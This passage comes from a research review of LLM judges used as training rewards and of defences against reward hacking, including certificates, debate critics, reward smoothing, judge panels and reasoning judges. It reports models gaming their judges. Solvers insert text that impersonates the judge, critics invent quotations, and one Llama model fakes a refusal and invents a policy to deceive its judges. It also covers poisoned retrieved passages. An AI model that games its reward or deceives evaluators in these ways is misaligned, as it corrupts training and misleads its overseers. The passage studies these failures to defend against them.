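On MS MARCO, a collection of search questions, the model answered correctly 71% of the time when a fifth of the retrieved passages were poisoned, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time. These results were measured against particular attacks, whereas the certificate bounds how far malicious passages can move the averaged embedding.

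This guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's because a small movement can still change the answer. Two passages that differ only in the word "not" often have similar embeddings. Tan and colleagues measure movement as an angle and limit it to three times the radius of a ball that contains most of the subsets. Two embeddings can't be more than 180 degrees apart, so the limit rules nothing out once that radius reaches 60 degrees. They also describe their assumptions inconsistently. They first say that the method doesn't require clean and poisoned passages to be clearly separated, but later rely on a separability assumption to argue that the result stays close to the clean passages.

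### Counting words and counting sources

All the word-level certificates are open to the objection that the number of changed words is a poor measure of the change in meaning. A radius of two includes replacing "hack into" with "log into", which should change the verdict, but excludes a careful paraphrase that changes 20 words and keeps the meaning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that future guarantees may need a measure closer to meaning.

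A limit on the number of changed tokens still helps against low-effort attacks. Retraining a judge on known attack strings often leaves it vulnerable to new ones, whereas a certificate covers every string within its budget. But the budget has to match the kind of change the attack makes. Certificates for two replaced tokens don't cover the near-empty answers and added instructions that misled judges earlier, because those attacks replaced a whole answer or inserted text.

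The reply is more convincing for documents. An adversary who wants to corrupt three of the top ten search results has to create three pages and get all of them ranked highly, so each additional passage takes more work. That extra work disappears if the same agent supplies all ten documents, as a consultant does, or can publish under ten names as easily as one.

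## Judges as a training signal

A judge's rare errors do more damage when a model learns from its verdicts. If the judge only checks finished work, wrongly accepting one answer in a thousand does no harm beyond that answer. In training, the model learns to write more answers like the one wrongly accepted, so the error becomes more common.

Several of the experiments below use GRPO, a training algorithm that has the model write a group of answers, often eight, to each question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the spread of the rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

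A model can learn a trick only if it tries the trick and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues calculate a trick's exposure by multiplying how often the model tries it by how often the judge then accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. A trick that is accepted more often, 90% of the time, but appears in only 1% of answers earns about two.

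Tricks took hold in 12 of 36 runs against seven judges. The first trick to take hold always had the highest exposure, but it was the judge's most frequently accepted trick in only 6 of the 12 runs. Each successful trick had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before it took hold.

Lyu and colleagues had to prime the model with examples of the tricks, because it produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers on its own. In three runs without priming, none of the tricks became common within 300 steps. A flaw that the model almost never triggers by chance may therefore stay harmless for a while.

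The model also learned tricks only on hard questions. If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each has an advantage of about 0.5. On a question the model rarely solves, a trick may be the only answer that receives a reward.

A model can learn to exploit a judge without using any recognizable trick. Wang trained the small arithmetic model described earlier, using several frozen judges and, for comparison, the exact answers. The table shows results on new problems before training and after 150 steps.

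| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Exact answers | – | 61% → 65% |

The larger Qwen judges did less harm, but no judge detectably improved the model's accuracy. Late in training, even the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted about half of the wrong answers.

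How far a grader's errors spread depends on whether they follow a pattern. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", which earned half as much as an accepted answer. One of their graders accepted an arbitrary 35% of all possible wrong answers. After training, this grader accepted 83% to 85% of the wrong answers its model gave on the training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new ones. The model had memorized individual rewarded errors and learned nothing general from them.

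A patterned error had a very different effect. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama 3.1 8B refused to name 98% of the other former-state capitals it had previously known. When Yue and Vance used a more lenient grader and changed only its verdicts on those 12 answers by hand, the refusal rate rose from 5% to 90%. The training set had 750 questions, and the loss was not visible in overall accuracy or the overall rate of "I don't know".

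### Training with an opponent

An opponent could point out such errors before the judge rewards them. Kenton and colleagues tested this in an August 2026 debate-training experiment on competition-style mathematics. They trained a single model both to solve problems and to act as a critic, arguing against the solver's answer in a short comment. A weaker, frozen judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favored the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

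The judge's reliability was measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when they are no better than chance. Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily while the reward rose, and the solver's accuracy declined after an early peak. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it, compared with 77.3% when exact answers replaced the judge. The two-point gain is small, but avoiding the later decline is more valuable because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

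Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these habits, though it still relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

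The critic often conceded at first but rarely did later, even though its usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It learned to point out skipped steps, which convinced the judge, and to quibble about the wording of problems, which seldom won a majority of votes.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. A critic helped this judge too, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With three turns, the weakened judge supported nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge did with two. The third turn did not help the standard judge, which matches what Elasky and colleagues found when they tested rebuttals without training.

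With the weakened judge, accuracy improved even though the agents learned to bluff. In the two-turn debates, the critic routinely invented quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. In the three-turn debates, the solver's reply added bold text, capitals and accusations.

The benefit also depended on limiting the length of the critic's comments and training the critic alongside the solver. Without a word limit, the critic wrote ever longer comments and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training without such limits probably leads to exploiting the judge by default. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Using a critic that did not learn alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic.

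Slower training may explain some of the delay in exploitation. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. The higher peak is harder to explain this way, but the evidence for it comes from four debate runs and three runs without a critic, all in mathematics.

A better critic might not be enough to close the remaining gap. In two further tests, Kenton and colleagues set the critic's reward using the true answers, which the critic did not see. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it was rewarded for classifying them correctly, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

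### Smoothing applied to the reward model

Developers can give less weight to verdicts that look fragile instead of adding an opponent. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, borrow the certified radius from randomized smoothing. Their radius measures changes to the reward model, whereas the certificates in the last two sections covered changes to the input.

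The reward model first turns an answer into a list of numbers, called features. Its last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Ono and colleagues calculate how far these weights would have to move before an answer's advantage changed sign, since the sign decides whether training makes the answer more or less likely:

radius = |advantage| / distance between the answer's features and the group's average features

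The last layer is linear, so this radius is exact for changes to that layer and requires no random copies. Training then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is the amount of error in the weights the developer wants to guard against. The table shows this calculation for two answers with ε set to 0.1.

| Advantage | Feature distance | Radius | Multiplier | Advantage used in training |
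|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.05 | −1 | −0.2 |

The reward model scored both answers above average, but training makes the second one less likely because a small change in the weights would have put its score below average. The method sets ε to reverse the sign for a chosen share of each batch.

Ono and colleagues tested the method on summarization and instruction following. They used a separate model as a proxy for true quality and had it compare the trained model's answers with reference answers. The table shows how often it judged the trained model's answer to be better.

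| Task and model | Ordinary training | With the multiplier | Best of three other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0% | 60.0% | 47.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9% | 66.0% | 78.3% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6% | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9% | 48.6% | 38.3% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3% | 50.8% | 48.6% |

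The method adds almost no computing time, and it helped most when the reward model had learned from few examples. It still needed a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. When Ono and colleagues made that penalty very small, quality collapsed with or without the multiplier. They chose every method's settings using the model that stood in for true quality, which a developer without such a model couldn't do.

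The larger limitation is that the radius does not measure whether the reward model is right. When the reward model is confidently wrong about an answer, the radius can still be large, and training then reinforces the error at nearly full strength.

### Would a certified judge make training safe?

A developer might instead use a judge with a certificate for the text it reads. If no small change can reverse its verdict, the argument goes, then training can't find one that does. The argument needs four premises:

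1. The model can make only the kind of change that the certificate covers.
2. The certified radius is larger than the number of changes the model can make.
3. The smoothed judge is still accurate.
4. The guarantee holds over all the verdicts in the training run.

A model that writes the whole answer is not limited to changing a few tokens. There is no original answer to count changes from, and the model can add a comment impersonating the judge as easily as it can change a number. The certificate fits better if the model controls only a small part of the input, such as one of ten documents that the judge reads separately.

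Even if the developer counts changes from a correct 200-word solution, the model can change all 200 words. The certified safety detectors in the last section typically tolerated only about two changed tokens.

As with the safety detectors, a larger radius could make the judge worse. The wrong solution about Randy's pictures differs from the correct one only in the total, which appears twice. If a judge accepted the correct solution with a certificate for two altered words, the certificate would guarantee that the judge also accepted the wrong one.

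Accuracy matters more in training than in a robustness test, because a certificate protects wrong verdicts as well as right ones. A wrong answer that the judge accepts with a large radius is a reliable source of reward. Across Wang's 12 pairings of model and judge, judges that were initially worse at separating right answers from wrong ones tended to end up accepting more wrong answers. Smoothing that makes a judge less accurate could therefore increase exploitation overall, even while it blocks sparse attacks.

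The large number of verdicts is the easiest problem to fix. Suppose each certificate has a failure probability of 0.001 because the judge estimates its vote from random copies. Over 100,000 verdicts, the expected number of false certificates can be as high as 100. Even one of Lyu and colleagues' short runs used 76,800 verdicts.

The developer can keep the chance of any false certificate among 100,000 verdicts below 1% by lowering the failure probability to one in ten million per verdict. If the judge gives the same verdict on every copy, the developer then needs 153 copies instead of 66 to show that the verdict's true share is at least 90%. The judge would have to read about 15 million copies for all 100,000 verdicts. Methods that vote over fixed groups of items avoid sampling error.

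A false certificate results from an unlucky draw and doesn't always mean a wrong verdict. Judging by Yue and Vance's arbitrary grader, training on a hundred scattered errors would probably have little effect on how the model answers new questions. But a hundred could be too many if a single wrong approval does serious harm.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained research assistant is safe. One of the claims the developer must defend is that the assistant's error rate can't lead to unacceptable outcomes where it is deployed. A limit on the error rate is enough only if the deployment can tolerate some errors.

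### What other safeguards cover and cost

| Design choice | What it can protect against | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's side draws the evidence | A one-sided selection | Random draws can miss a flaw in one place |
| The judge may abstain | Verdicts on inadequate evidence | Training still has to treat the answer in some way |
| An opponent | Errors that the opponent finds and the judge can check | Slower training, and a second agent that can exploit the judge |
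| Several different judges | Weaknesses that only some judges have | More computation, and little help with shared errors |
| Retraining the judge | Known tricks | Trusted answers, and the next trick |

Random sampling works well when evidence is spread over many items. But if a 100-step solution contains one wrong step and the judge checks five steps at random, it will miss the error 95% of the time.

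When a judge abstains, the developer has to decide what reward to give the model. A reward of zero treats the answer as wrong, and the model may learn to avoid the whole subject, as it did with former states. Leaving the answer out of training avoids this, but the model learns nothing from the questions that are hardest for the judge.

Yue and Vance found that training a model to say "I don't know" may not require a judge. They rewarded the model for giving the answer that most of the samples it produced before training agreed on, and for abstaining when those samples disagreed. On average, this worked about as well as training with the answer key. The models still refused to give 9% to 11% of the former-state capitals they had known.

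A judge that has been retrained or patched to reject one trick can still be fooled by another. Lyu and colleagues repeated two training runs with a rule against the trick that had taken hold the first time. A different trick took hold in both, only 10 steps later than the original in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

Developers can also limit how far training moves the model, much as quantilization limited the selector in the pixel experiment. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model learning arithmetic soon began to fool a small judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. A penalty on moving away from the starting model prevented most of this, and a penalty on large gradients gave better final accuracy. However, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*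 that penalizing movement away from the starting model did not stop exploitation on open-ended tasks.

### Panels of judges

A panel helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If k judges have an average correlation of c between their errors, the effective number of independent judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

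The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates reached about 94%. When all nine real judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one.

More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Mixing six frontier models with five smaller open ones raised the effective number to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models, so a developer shouldn't choose a panel by its effective number alone.

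These figures describe errors on ordinary inputs, whereas training selects for errors that the panel misses. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a model learned to produce arithmetic answers that it would judge correct. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. A panel of three judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all three judges did, accepted 44% of wrong answers before this training and 55% afterwards. Using the panel's verdict as the reward did not help.

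Averaging the judges' scores also failed in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). With four different models as judges, accuracy on school arithmetic rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising.

Maloyan's panel of seven models made an attack much less successful, but this does not contradict these results. A string that exploits a weakness specific to one model may fail on the others, but all of them can accept a fluent solution with one wrong sum.

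### Judges that reason at length

A judge that works through an answer before scoring it should be harder to fool. Liu and colleagues trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model, and used them to train other models on open-ended requests. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others also learned to reproduce the larger model's reasoning.

The judges without reasoning failed in the familiar way, with scores from the small judge rising to the maximum while scores from the large one fell. Larger judges delayed the failure, but neither they nor detailed grading criteria written by the large model prevented it.

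With the reasoning judges, scores from the large model also rose. But Liu and colleagues read the answers of one of the best-scoring models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that it had learned to deceive both judges. When asked for an essay on habits for success, it wrote that the platform's policy forbade essays, marked the end of its response, praised its own refusal and invented a policy to justify it. It used this strategy consistently in more than 100 answers they checked.

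The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public test judged here by GPT-4.1, the model scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. Rewriting the large judge's instructions to catch the pattern did not help.

Longer reasoning by the judges did lead to better scores from the large judge. Judges that used an average of 43 tokens were exploited sooner and more severely than those that used 200, and the best results came from judges that used nearly 1,000. Judges that learned to reason without seeing the large model's reasoning failed like those that didn't reason. The successful judges may therefore have learned the large model's blind spots along with its skill. Running them also took as many processors as training the model.

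Reasoning protects better against false acceptances if the judge reaches its own answer before it uses the answer it is judging. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, rewarding a model only when its answer matched one the judge had worked out independently kept the false acceptance rate at zero throughout training. But that judge could solve about 93% of the problems the model got wrong. A judge weaker than the model would reject many correct answers because it couldn't find them itself.
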